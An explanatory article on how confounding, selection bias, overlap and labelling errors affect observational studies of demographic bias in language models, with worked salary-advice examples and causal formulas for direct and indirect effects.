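# Confounding and sampling bias in observational studies of demographic bias in language models

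## What an observational study of model bias is, and what can mislead it

A language model is a program that has learned from large collections of text to continue or answer text it is given. Researchers say a model has demographic bias when its results, or their accuracy, differ systematically between groups of people, such as women and men or speakers of different dialects. They look for it mainly through experiments and observational studies. In an experiment, the researcher changes only the part of a text that signals the writer's group and compares the model's outputs. In an observational study, the researcher collects texts that people of different groups wrote for their own purposes (tweets, product reviews, essays, chat logs), runs the model on them and compares the groups' results. The researcher did not assign who wrote what, so the texts differ in many ways besides the identity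 of their writers.

### The basic design

The central calculation is a subtraction. The model's response to each text *i* yields a number *y*: a recommended salary, a sentiment score, or simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With *n* texts from each group, the gap between groups A and B is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} y_i - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} y_i$$

Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, call this kind of difference in means the "naive" estimator because it does not adjust for other differences between the two sets.

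A gap between groups can be in a model's outputs or in its errors. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, call these outcome disparity and error disparity. Their standard example of error disparity is the "Wall Street Journal effect". Programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on were trained on that newspaper's articles from the 1980s and 1990s, and they make more mistakes the less a writer resembles the newspaper's typical author of that time. To measure an error gap, a researcher needs the right answer for every text. Measuring an outcome gap requires a view of what the outputs should look like across groups, which is harder to come by.

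Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) applied this design to chatbots in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models, in which the participants had also reported their gender, ethnicity, age, religion and other characteristics. After each conversation they added a new question, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor or what starting salary to ask for, and recorded the model's answer. They wrote the questions so that the right answer would not depend on who was asking. Because they used the same questions with every conversation, any difference between groups had to come from the conversation history. The study counts as observational because those histories came from existing conversations, even though the researchers controlled the exact wording of the final question.

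### What an experiment does differently

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), by contrast, ran a controlled experiment for *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. They sent 80,000 requests for negotiation advice to four models, varying the candidate's first name and matching pronouns while keeping qualifications, experience and occupational context the same. All four models recommended higher salaries for the men, by amounts from $1,594 to $15,915. Topic and writing style cannot explain those gaps, because both were the same in the requests for men and women.

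The method descends from audits of human employers. In the best-known audit, fictitious job applications drew 50% more callbacks under white-sounding names than under distinctly black-sounding ones. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) takes that audit as a precedent. The team, at OpenAI, came closer to ordinary use by replaying real ChatGPT requests as if the user had a different name. They could replay only the first message of a chat, since a changed reply might have led the user to write something else next. They also note that swapping the name on a fixed request cannot detect bias that enters through differences in how groups write and what they write about.

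Researchers use found text mainly because real conversations vary in many more ways than prompts written for an experiment. Kearney and colleagues criticize earlier experiments for covering only a few well-studied dialects, above all African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), and for often putting them into the prompt in unnatural ways. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) measured topic, emotion, sentiment, politeness, concreteness, readability, length and punctuation in conversation histories. Few researchers writing a template would think to vary all of these, let alone in realistic combinations.

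There is also evidence that artificial tests predict little about realistic use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models on three short, contrived tests of gender stereotypes about occupations and three longer, more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for learners of English. The least biased model on the contrived tests was also the least biased on the longer tasks no more often than expected by chance. This gives limited support for using found text, because the researchers wrote the prompts for the realistic tasks too, and results on those tasks were largely uncorrelated with one another. The safer conclusion is that bias measured in one setting predicts little about bias in another.

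The remaining attraction of observational studies is that archives of real text include thousands of people, each writing in their own way. Sheer volume of text is less of an advantage, because experimenters can generate prompts by the million. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts.

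The same study shows a limit of experiments. It signalled race to the models through names, dialect, conversation histories and explicit labels, and measured how far each signal shifted the answer to each prompt. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, but the shifts for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 across different types of signal. So an experiment on names measures the effect of names, and it would be a mistake to report the result as the effect of being Black or a woman.

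Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, want audits to use requests with identical content and identity signals that occur naturally in people's messages. These requirements conflict because natural messages contain many details that both signal identity and affect what a good answer would be. A job title, one of their examples, signals social status but is also useful to anyone giving career advice. Found text provides natural signals but not identical requests.

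Three problems recur in published observational studies of model bias. The groups may write about different topics, and the model may respond to the topic rather than the group. The people in the sample may not be typical of their groups, or may have entered the sample in different ways. In product reviews, one group may have liked the products less, and if so, a model that scores that group's reviews as more negative is correct.

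### The paths from group to output

A causal diagram helps to separate these problems. It has a node for each factor and an arrow wherever one factor may directly affect another. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that leaving out an arrow is a much stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect instead of just allowing for it.

The diagram for a study of found text needs five nodes: group, topic, style, opinion and model output. Arrows run from group to topic, style and opinion, because people's circumstances shape what they write about, how they write and what they think. Topic, style and opinion each have an arrow to model output. Topic also has arrows to style and opinion, since people write differently about a tax form than about a holiday, and some kinds of product attract more complaints than others.

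No arrow runs directly from group to output, because the model receives only text. Unlike an employer at an interview, who can see the applicant, a language model can respond to a writer's group only through something in its input, such as a dialect, a stated identity, a stored name or an earlier conversation. Asking whether the model treats group A differently therefore always means asking about one or more of the paths through the text, and a researcher has to say which. Someone studying dialect bias wants to measure the path through style alone, so the effects of topic and opinion have to be separated out.

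A confounder, in the strict sense used by Keith and colleagues, influences both the supposed cause and the effect. For example, a person's occupation may affect both whether they smoke and how long they live, which would distort a comparison of smokers with non-smokers. Studies of demographic groups need a slightly looser definition, because a factor such as a tweet's topic can distort a comparison between racial groups without influencing anyone's race. Here a confounder is any factor that is associated with group membership in the sample and also affects the model's output, but is not part of the effect under study.

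A mediator is a factor through which group membership affects the output. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish mediators from confounders in an analysis of software that Florida courts used to predict reoffending. They treat a defendant's age and gender as confounders, since race does not cause them, and the numbers of earlier offences as mediators, since race may influence those, for instance through policing.

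Topic can be a mediator or a confounder, and researchers can't tell which from the outputs alone. When a user asks a chatbot about vacancies because she has lost her job, her situation determined the topic. If people in her group lose their jobs more often, topic is a mediator. In other data, the researchers chose the topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues also used the Community Alignment Dataset, where 19,981 of the 26,521 English conversations opened with one of 560 ready-made prompts. An imbalance of topics among those openings would reflect how the prompts were distributed, not the participants' lives. Even in PRISM, only 3,113 of the conversations were fully unguided. For the rest, the organisers told people to discuss something controversial or connected with their values.

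### A worked example

Suppose a model advises people on what salary to ask for. It suggests $80,000 to everyone after a conversation about searching for a job, and $90,000 to everyone after a conversation about travel (the numbers are invented). The two demographic groups being compared differ only in how often they talk about each subject.

| | Job-search talk | Travel talk | Average suggestion |
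|---|---|---|---|
| Model's suggestion | $80,000 | $90,000 | |
| Group A's conversations | 70% | 30% | $83,000 |
| Group B's conversations | 30% | 70% | $87,000 |

Group A's average is 0.7 × $80,000 + 0.3 × $90,000 = $83,000. Group B's shares are reversed, so its average is 0.3 × $80,000 + 0.7 × $90,000 = $87,000, which is $4,000 higher.

This gap affects users, since the model advises members of group A to ask for $4,000 less on average. But the model gives the same advice in response to the same text. If a member of group B had written the same words about job search, the model would still have suggested $80,000. Whether such a gap counts as bias depends on the purpose of the study. The mechanism is plausible, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that talking about job search lowers the salaries real models suggest and talking about luxury travel raises them, though the gaps between groups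 were far smaller.

The arithmetic has a general form. Let α be the amount the model adds for group B's identity signals when the topic is the same, β the amount it adds for travel over job search, and λ the difference between the groups' shares of travel talk. Then

$$\text{gap} = \alpha + \lambda\beta$$

which here is 0 + 0.4 × $10,000. Plečko and Bareinboim derive the same expression for a famous case, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men had the higher admission rate. In their simplified version the difference is 14 percentage points. Men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, acceptance there is 70 points more likely, and gender has no effect of its own: 0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Department stands where topic stands in the salary example.

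Many other values of α and β would produce the same $4,000 gap. If topic had no effect (β = 0) and the model took $4,000 off every suggestion to group A, the overall averages could be the same as before. The model could even favour group A. If α were −$1,000 and β were $12,500, members of group A would receive $1,000 more than members of group B on either topic, but would still average $4,000 less overall because they spend much more of their time on the topic that brings low suggestions. All three models give the same overall gap, but comparing the groups within each topic distinguishes them, with differences of $0, $4,000 and −$1,000. This comparison is enough here because only topic and group matter in the example. Real text always has other features that the researcher has not measured, and Plečko and Bareinboim show that even unlimited data will not identify the mechanism behind a gap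 without assumptions about the diagram.

### Selection bias and overlap

The claim that the $4,000 gap is real for users depended on the unstated assumption that the 70% and 30% describe users in general. Suppose instead that both groups talk about job search half the time in everyday use, but the researchers recruited group A through a job centre and group B through a travel site. The sample would still show a $4,000 gap, even though both groups would average $85,000 in everyday use.

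Selection bias is an error that arises because the people or texts in a sample differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. Shah and colleagues stress that it depends on the target population. The same sample may suit a conclusion about visitors to job centres but be biased for one about the public.

Differences in topic between demographic groups seem to vary from sample to sample. In PRISM, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that younger people talked more about job search and women more about travel. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compares the topics of men and women in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and no difference within a country was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Men and women there may still use ChatGPT for different things, and the two studies sorted topics differently. But these results are reason enough not to assume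 that one sample's mix of topics applies to another population.

Selection can also create a link between two things that are unrelated in the wider population. Keith and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a college gives scholarships only to students with unusual musical talent or very high grades. Musical talent and grades may be unrelated among all students, but a scholarship holder who cannot play an instrument almost certainly has high grades. The scholarship is a collider, which is a factor that two others both influence, and looking only at cases selected by a collider distorts the comparison. A dataset of reviews that readers voted helpful could have the same problem if the reviewer's style and opinion both affect the votes.

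Comparing like with like also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of text in the comparison must occur in both groups. If group A talked only about job search and group B only about travel, the gap would be $10,000, and no calculation could separate the effect of topic from the effect of group, because no topic would appear in both groups.

A lack of overlap is easy to see with two topics. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) explains that it is harder to avoid when researchers describe texts in detail. A coarse description leaves out confounders, but a very detailed one may reveal which side of the comparison each text belongs to, leaving no matching texts on the other side. The paper compares texts by a property of the wording, such as positive sentiment, but its mathematical result holds for any two-way label, including the writer's group. Let *R* be the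 lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when guessing the group from the description. The share of texts whose probability of coming from group B lies between *a* and 1 − *a* is at most *R*/*a*. If a classifier can guess the group with 1% error, at most 10% of the texts have between a 10% and a 90% chance of coming from group B, and the other 90% or more have few counterparts in the opposite group.

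## Deciding which difference counts as bias

Researchers who find a gap between two groups often adjust for other differences, such as topic or writing style. Whether they should adjust depends on what they want to know. In the salary example, the overall gap of $4,000 and the gap of zero within each topic are both correct answers to different questions.

### Three questions about the same texts

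The broadest question is whether groups get different outputs or error rates when they use the model, whatever the cause. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries should not adjust for topic, style or sentiment (the opinion a text expresses), because these are all part of how women use the chatbot. The company's main concern is whether the sample reflects real use. If researchers chose the topics, as they did with the ready-made prompts in the Community Alignment Dataset, they need to correct the mix of topics to match real use.

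A narrower question is whether the model responds differently to the way a group writes when the content is the same. This is the usual question about dialect. Answering it requires texts from both groups with the same topic and sentiment, but style must be free to differ because its effect is being studied.

The question of identity is whether the model infers who is writing and changes its answer for that reason. But style can also affect the output without any such inference. A model may give a worse answer to a question in AAE because it associates the dialect with Black speakers, or because it was trained on little AAE and misreads the grammar. Comparing AAE texts with SAE texts cannot separate these explanations. To isolate the response to identity, a researcher has to keep style fixed here too and change only a name or a stated identity.

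| What the researcher wants to know | Topic | Style | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results: do the groups get different outputs in use? | Leave as found | Leave as found | Leave as found |
| Style: does the model respond to how a group writes? | Hold fixed | Let it differ | Hold fixed |
| Identity: does the model respond to the group it infers? | Hold fixed | Hold fixed | Hold fixed |

US law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means intentionally discriminating against someone because of their race or sex. Disparate impact means that a policy harms a group without justification, regardless of intent. The question of identity is close to disparate treatment, while the question of results is closer to disparate impact, except that disparate impact covers only unjustified gaps.

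The answers can differ in real data. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) examined 1,637 drug-possession cases in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 46% of them, at nearly the same rate for Black and white people, which gives little sign of disparate treatment. But 62% of the charged cases involved a Black person, far above the Black share of the county's residents.

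### Adjusting for too much

Leaving out a relevant control causes omitted-variable bias. If loan officers consider applicants' payment history, which differs by race but is missing from the researcher's data, a regression may suggest discrimination where there is none. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives this example and also describes the opposite error, included-variable bias. This arises when researchers control for something that correlates with group membership but does not justify the decision.

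Adjusting for a mediator has the same result. It removes the part of the effect that passes through the mediator, which is called over-control. In the formula gap = α + λβ, comparing the groups within each topic keeps α and discards λβ. This is right for someone studying style or identity, but someone studying results also needs λβ.

The classic legal case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which drastically reduced the number of eligible Black employees, although the diploma had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would compare Black and white employees with the same schooling, so it would probably show a smaller racial gap, even though the diploma rule was what excluded Black employees. Controlling for neighbourhood would similarly hide redlining, the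 practice of refusing mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods.

Jung and colleagues measured how much the choice of controls changes the estimated disparity in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the minority groups. Controlling for everything the police had recorded before the frisk reduced the ratio to about 1.2. When the researchers instead controlled only for each person's chance of carrying a weapon, estimated from all the recorded information, the ratio rose to about 2.

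The long list of controls had included items such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Controlling for risk alone also accounted for the higher rate of weapons among the white people officers stopped (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people).

In a simulation, the same team made frisks depend on every recorded variable except race. Controlling for all those variables correctly showed no disparate treatment. Controlling only for the risk of carrying a weapon correctly showed a disparate impact. Minority pedestrians had 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds of being frisked because the simulated officers were responding to factors that had little to do with weapons.

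A content filter could behave in the same way if it flagged posts containing certain harmless words that are more common in AAE. A researcher who controlled for those words would find that the filter treats both groups alike, while one who controlled only for whether a post is abusive would find that it flags more harmless posts by AAE speakers. The second result is probably what a study of moderation should report, but it requires a trustworthy judgement of which posts are abusive, and human annotators may have the same bias as the filter. Jung and colleagues limit their method to decisions with a clearly measurable objective, such as finding a weapon in a frisk. Salary advice has no comparable outcome to check it against.

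Controlling for sentiment can also lead to over-control. Suppose a researcher matches texts using sentiment scores from a second language model, which rates AAE as more negative than it is. The AAE texts will then be more positive than the SAE texts they are paired with. If the model under study also rates AAE too negatively, the comparison will hide that bias.

### What an adjusted comparison assumes

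Gaebler and colleagues set out when an adjusted comparison measures a response to identity. In their main example, a police officer arrests someone and writes a report, and a prosecutor reads the report and decides whether to press charges. They define the cause as the race the prosecutor perceives, which an experimenter could in principle change by editing the report. Let *Z* be that perceived race, and let *Y*(*b*) and *Y*(*w*) be the decisions the prosecutor would make on the same case after perceiving the person as Black or as white. The effect of interest is

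$$E[Y(b) - Y(w) \mid \text{arrested}]$$

Since only one of the two decisions happens in any real case, the researcher has to compare different cases. This works under a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability:

$$Y(z) \perp Z \mid X, \text{arrested} \qquad \text{for } z = b, w$$

Here *X* is the recorded features of the case, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Among arrested people with the same recorded features, perceived race must carry no information about what the prosecutor would do under either perception. The condition fails if *X* omits a factor that influences charging and differs between the groups even among cases with the same *X*. Witness statements would be such a factor if prosecutors read them, the researcher did not have them, and they were more often available in white people's cases.

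The comparison also needs overlap between the groups. When both conditions hold, the effect among arrested people equals

$$\sum_x \big(E[Y \mid b, x] - E[Y \mid w, x]\big)\Pr(x)$$

which is the difference between the groups at each value of *X*, averaged according to how common that value is. Researchers can estimate it by matching or regression.

In simulations, the estimates were accurate even when the arrests were discriminatory, as long as the analysis included everything the prosecutor saw. When the researchers left out the officer's report, they underestimated discrimination in all 25 settings they tried, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time.

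The method can work even when arrests are unfair, because the officer writes the report before the prosecutor perceives anything. The officer writes it after perceiving the person's race, so the report may be a product of discrimination. It is therefore a mediator in a study of the whole process, but a study of the prosecutor alone should adjust for it.

The role of topic also depends on what the researcher is studying. A researcher studying results treats the user's group membership as the cause. Group membership comes before the choice of topic, so adjusting for a topic the user chose is over-control. For a researcher studying identity, the cause is the signal that reaches the model, and a difference in topic is a confounder. This is a good reason to follow Keith and colleagues' advice to draw the causal diagram before measuring anything in the text.

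Researchers who study language models, unlike those who study prosecutors, can observe all the information available to the decision-maker if they have the model's whole input, including any stored information about the user. In principle, they can then avoid omitted variables by controlling for the full text. But this leaves almost no overlap, because almost no two natural conversations differ only in an identity signal. Summarising the texts by features such as topic restores overlap but may violate ignorability again.

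In the real charging data, which covered 25,918 felony arrests, prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment, the rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower than the rate for white people, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. But the data lacked some of the information prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence. Gaebler and colleagues calculated that a missing factor as influential as the alleged offence could change the sign of the estimate.

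### Direct and indirect effects

A researcher can try to split the total gap into the parts that come through different causal paths, instead of choosing between the total gap and the adjusted one. Keith (2021), in *Social Measurement and Causal Inference with Text*, proposes a design for this with language as the mediator. Her example is whether US Supreme Court justices interrupt female lawyers because the lawyers are women or because of what they say and how they say it.

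Let *T* be the group the speaker appears to belong to (0 or 1), and let *M*(*t*) be the language the speaker would use as a member of group *t*. Then *Y*(*t*, *M*(*t*′)) is the response to a speaker who appears to belong to group *t* but uses the language of group *t*′. The natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

$$\text{NDE} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

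With men as group 0, the direct effect is the change in interruptions if a lawyer appeared to be a woman but still spoke in a way typical of men. The indirect effect is the change if the lawyer still appeared to be a man but spoke in a way typical of women. If there are no confounders to adjust for, the averages are

$$\text{NDE} = \sum_m \big(E[Y \mid m, 1] - E[Y \mid m, 0]\big)P(m \mid 0)$$

$$\text{NIE} = \sum_m E[Y \mid m, 0]\big(P(m \mid 1) - P(m \mid 0)\big)$$

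In a variant of the salary example, group A still talks about job search 70% of the time and group B 30%, but the model now suggests $1,000 more to group B on either topic.

| | Job-search talk | Travel talk | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $80,000 | $90,000 | $83,000 |
| Group B | $81,000 | $91,000 | $88,000 |

The total gap is $5,000. With group A as group 0 and topic as the mediator, the direct effect is 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $1,000. The indirect effect is $80,000 × (0.3 − 0.7) + $90,000 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $4,000.

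A researcher studying results would report $5,000 if the sample resembles real use. A researcher studying style would start from the $1,000 but still have to control for sentiment and finer differences in subject matter, which could raise or lower the figure.

These data cannot show whether the model responded to identity. The $1,000 might come from a dialect, a stated identity or some detail of the conversations that the two topic labels miss. Part of the $4,000 might also be a response to identity, if the model took travel talk as a sign of belonging to group B, though models seldom seem to infer identity from conversation. To find out, the researcher would have to change only the identity signal and run the model again.

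If two people have the same qualifications and are applying for the same job, an earlier chat about job hunting is a poor reason to suggest a lower salary to one of them. The $4,000 indirect effect is then as hard to defend as the $1,000 direct effect, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as explained and count only the direct effect as bias.

The two parts add up to the total here only because the $1,000 difference is the same on both topics. Suppose the model instead gave group B $300 more than group A after job-search talk and $1,300 more after travel talk. Group B's average would still be $88,000 and the indirect effect would still be $4,000, but the direct effect would fall to $600. The remaining $400 of the total arises because group B talks more about the topic on which it has the larger advantage. Weighting by group B's topics instead of group A's would give a direct effect of $1,000,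 so a study should report which group's topic mix it used.

Keith's design also rests on strong assumptions. It requires that no unmeasured factor distorts the links between group, language and response. If a researcher analyses several aspects of language one at a time, it also requires those aspects to be independent of one another within each group, once other confounders are accounted for. Keith notes that some sociolinguists would reject this second assumption because they think the way people speak grows out of their lives and so cannot be separated from what they say.

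She also warns against interpreting the direct effect as bias when some mediators are missing. This warning is especially relevant to found text. A language model receives only text, so the "direct" effect is the effect of everything in that text that the researcher has not counted as a mediator, and measuring one more feature of style could shrink that effect.

### The objection that identity cannot vary alone

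Separating identity from language in this way means imagining that one changes while the other stays the same. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds this idea in audit studies, fairness criteria for algorithms and US law. But Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is the wrong model of discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. Researchers who draw an arrow from sex to another factor in a causal diagram treat the two as separate things, and assume that one link can change while the others stay the same.

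Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to religion. It makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from Sunday Mass, the pope and belief in the resurrection, because these help make Catholicism what it is. In the Berkeley admissions case, men were admitted at a higher rate than women overall (44% to 35%), but the gap disappeared within departments. The usual analysis treats choice of department as a mediator. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. They doubt that admission rates in an imagined world without that association could show whether the real process was fair.

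Researchers cannot change a writer's race and leave the rest of the writer's life as it was. The standard reply is to study a signal they can change, such as the name on a request, instead of the person. Gaebler and colleagues therefore define the cause as perceived race. Keith considers seven definitions of "gender" for her courtroom example and settles on a signal made up of clothes, hair, name and voice pitch. She rejects a stricter version that would give every woman the same face, clothes and voice, because she doubts the result would still be about gender in general.

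The reply is especially strong for language models because a researcher can run the same model on the same request with one word changed, as often as necessary, which is impossible with a judge.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite experiments in which distinctively Black names also prompted beliefs about social class and criminal records. Controlling for class removes part of the effect of perceived race if such beliefs are part of perceiving someone's race, but removes a confounder if they are separate from it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers often choose between these interpretations based on an unstated view of who deserves equal treatment. They do not object to empirical tests of discrimination, but want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires.

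This objection does not undermine the measured effect of changing a name, or a measured gap in results, which requires no imagined change to anyone's race. But like the findings of Tonneau and colleagues, it is a reason not to call the effect of changing a name "the effect of race". A study of salary advice could instead report the effect of changing the name while keeping occupation and experience the same, and argue that any social class the name suggests is no reason to recommend a different salary.

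## Choosing speakers and identifying their groups

After deciding which difference to measure, a researcher needs texts by real people and a group label for each person. The choice of people can cause selection bias, and the labels may be wrong or may measure something other than the intended group.

### How speakers enter a sample

Twitter was long a popular source of found text because its messages were public and informal. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) used it to build TwitterAAE, a collection of tweets for studying AAE. They started with an archive of 16 billion messages from 2013, of which only 90 million, about 0.6%, had coordinates that matched a US census area. They then removed retweets, messages with links or at least three hashtags, and all messages from users with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets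 by 2.8 million people. Later researchers rewrote some of the TwitterAAE tweets in SAE.

The sample consists of people who shared their location, mostly from a phone, and had a modest following. Blodgett and colleagues acknowledge that such users are unusual, but expect comparisons between races within the sample to be reasonable. That holds only if location sharing selects the same kinds of people in each group. If the Black users who shared their location were mostly teenagers and the white users mostly middle-aged, a difference in age would look like a difference in dialect.

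Routine data cleaning also affects which speakers a study includes. Researchers often discard messages that a program classifies as non-English. Blodgett and colleagues found that langid.py, a popular open-source language identifier, rejected 13.2% of their AAE-like tweets but only 7.6% of tweets in language typical of white users. They read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own software had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. The programs rejected tweets more often the more AAE-like they were, so a study that filters its data this way loses a disproportionate share of the texts it wants to examine.

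Paid recruitment gives researchers more control. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where people do online tasks for money, and paid them £9 an hour. They wanted participants from every part of the world, but could choose only among Prolific workers who spoke fluent English and lived in their country of birth. All 6,584 such workers in Africa lived in South Africa.

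For the US and the UK, Kirk and colleagues used samples that Prolific had matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific matches each characteristic separately, so combinations can be missing. There were no Asian women aged 45 to 54, for example. When the team resampled the participants to fit the census more closely, only 243 people remained in the UK and 230 in the US, and some groups were still off by up to about seven percentage points. Paid workers may also be unusual in ways the census does not record. Several PRISM participants said they used language models for online studies like this one.

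People also differ in their willingness to state their identity. PRISM asked everyone about ethnicity and lost about 6% of participants (86 people) to the "prefer not to say" category, which also includes some answers too ambiguous to classify. The loss is likely to be much larger when a researcher searches an archive for people who mention their identity. Those people may also write about it more often than others in their group, which gives a model more explicit signals than it would normally receive.

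Balancing a sample by one attribute after collecting it can link that attribute to the one being studied. Shah and colleagues give the example of a researcher who balances texts by the writers' age before studying sentiment. If the texts from the rarer age group happen to be mostly positive, age and sentiment become linked in the balanced sample.

### Inferring dialect from place and words

Blodgett and colleagues did not know the race of anyone in their data. They decided against guessing it from names, because Twitter profiles contain little information and many of the names are obviously not real. Instead they combined census data with the words people used:

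1. They found the census block group from which each tweet came, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and looked up the proportions of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian.
2. They averaged these proportions over each user's tweets. Someone who sent half their tweets from an area that is 90% Black and half from one that is 30% Black would get a value of 60%.
3. They fitted a statistical model with four "topics", one for each census category. A topic here is a list of probabilities for 191,873 words, and has nothing to do with subject matter. The model treats each tweet as a mixture of the four topics, and expects the mixture to resemble the user's census proportions.
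4. They scored each user by the proportion of their words that the model attributed to the Black-aligned topic.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on the probability that a particular word *w* in a tweet comes from topic *k*:

$$p(k \mid w) \propto \phi_k(w) \cdot \frac{N_k + \alpha\pi_k}{N + \alpha}$$

Here φₖ(*w*) is the frequency of the word in topic *k*, πₖ is the census proportion for the user's neighbourhood, *N* is the number of other words in the tweet, and *N*ₖ is the number of those that the model currently attributes to topic *k*. Blodgett and colleagues set the constant α to 10, which gives the census proportions as much weight as ten words. The calculation goes through the whole collection hundreds of times, updating the attributions and the word frequencies together.

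The method does find AAE. The team checked 31 spellings that earlier researchers had linked to AAE pronunciation, and 30 were at least as common in the Black-aligned topic as in the others. "Sholl" (for "sure") was about 1,800 times as common there. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common in the final AAE-like collection as in the white-aligned one.

To build those two collections, the researchers kept only users with a score of at least 80% for one of the two topics and a combined score below 5% for the Hispanic and Asian topics. This yielded 830,000 AAE-like tweets and 7.3 million white-aligned ones, together 14% of the 59.2 million. The other 86% include tweets by people who switch between AAE and SAE.

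A simplified example shows how demanding the cut-off is. Suppose a user's neighbourhood is half Black, all their tweets have nine words, dialect words occur only in the Black-aligned topic, and other words are equally common in every topic. With three dialect words per tweet, the model attributes each of the other six words to the Black-aligned topic with a probability of (3 + 5)/(3 + 10), or 62%. The user's score is then 74%, below the 80% cut-off. Reaching 80% takes four dialect words per tweet in this neighbourhood, six in one that is 20% Black, and none in one that is 80% Black. The cut-off therefore keeps only heavily marked writing from mixed or mostly white areas, but may admit fairly ordinary writing from mostly Black areas.

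The two collections contain users with extreme scores, so the gap between them can be larger than the gap between typical Black and white users. In an invented example, a model's error rate rises steadily from 5% for users with a score of 0 to 15% for those with a score of 100%. Collections with average scores of 10% and 90% would differ by 8 percentage points. If the average white user scored 20% and the average Black user 50%, the gap between typical users would be only 3 points. Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American.

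A stricter cut-off does not simply select purer AAE either. When the team scored individual tweets, three grammatical constructions typical of AAE were most frequent at scores of 70% to 80% and became rarer above that. The highest-scoring tweets were also shorter, averaging 7.1 words compared with 9.4 overall. A model may make more mistakes on short tweets because they provide less context, so a study of the highest-scoring tweets risks mistaking an effect of length for an effect of dialect.

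The white-aligned tweets are not a sample of SAE either. A dictionary of more than 600,000 words lacked 58% of the words most typical of these tweets, compared with 79% of the words most typical of the AAE-like tweets.

### Self-reports, names and the cost of wrong labels

Kirk and colleagues asked participants to describe their ethnicity in their own words, since no fixed list would suit people from 75 countries. Participants gave 264 different answers. A language model sorted these into broad categories but made errors such as classifying "American" as white, so two researchers checked the results. They agreed on 94% of cases and discussed the rest.

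TwitterAAE's scores mainly measure how people write, which may not match how they identify. For example, a PRISM participant who self-identifies as Black may write in standard English. Self-reported identity therefore suits a study that compares results between groups, while a dialect score suits a study of writing style.

Many archives, such as collections of reviews, contain names but no self-reported gender. Researchers can then guess a person's gender from which gender is more common among people with the same first name. This fails for invented names and is unreliable for names that both men and women use. It also cannot identify non-binary people, of whom PRISM has 21. But if the name is also in the input to the model under study, the guess may be more relevant than the person's actual gender, because the model can only respond to what the name suggests.

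Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and the labelling puts 20% of each in the other group. The people with the label B are then 80% B and 20% A, and vice versa. If the true averages are μ_A and μ_B,

$$\text{observed gap} = (0.8\mu_B + 0.2\mu_A) - (0.8\mu_A + 0.2\mu_B) = 0.6(\mu_B - \mu_A)$$

A true gap of $4,000 would appear as $2,400. In general, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *e*_A − *e*_B, where *e*_A and *e*_B are the proportions of people in each labelled group who are mislabelled.

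The loss is greater when one group is small. If a sample has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 20% of each are again mislabeled, the group labeled B contains 80 people from B and 180 from A. The observed gap is then 28% of the true one, or about $1,100.

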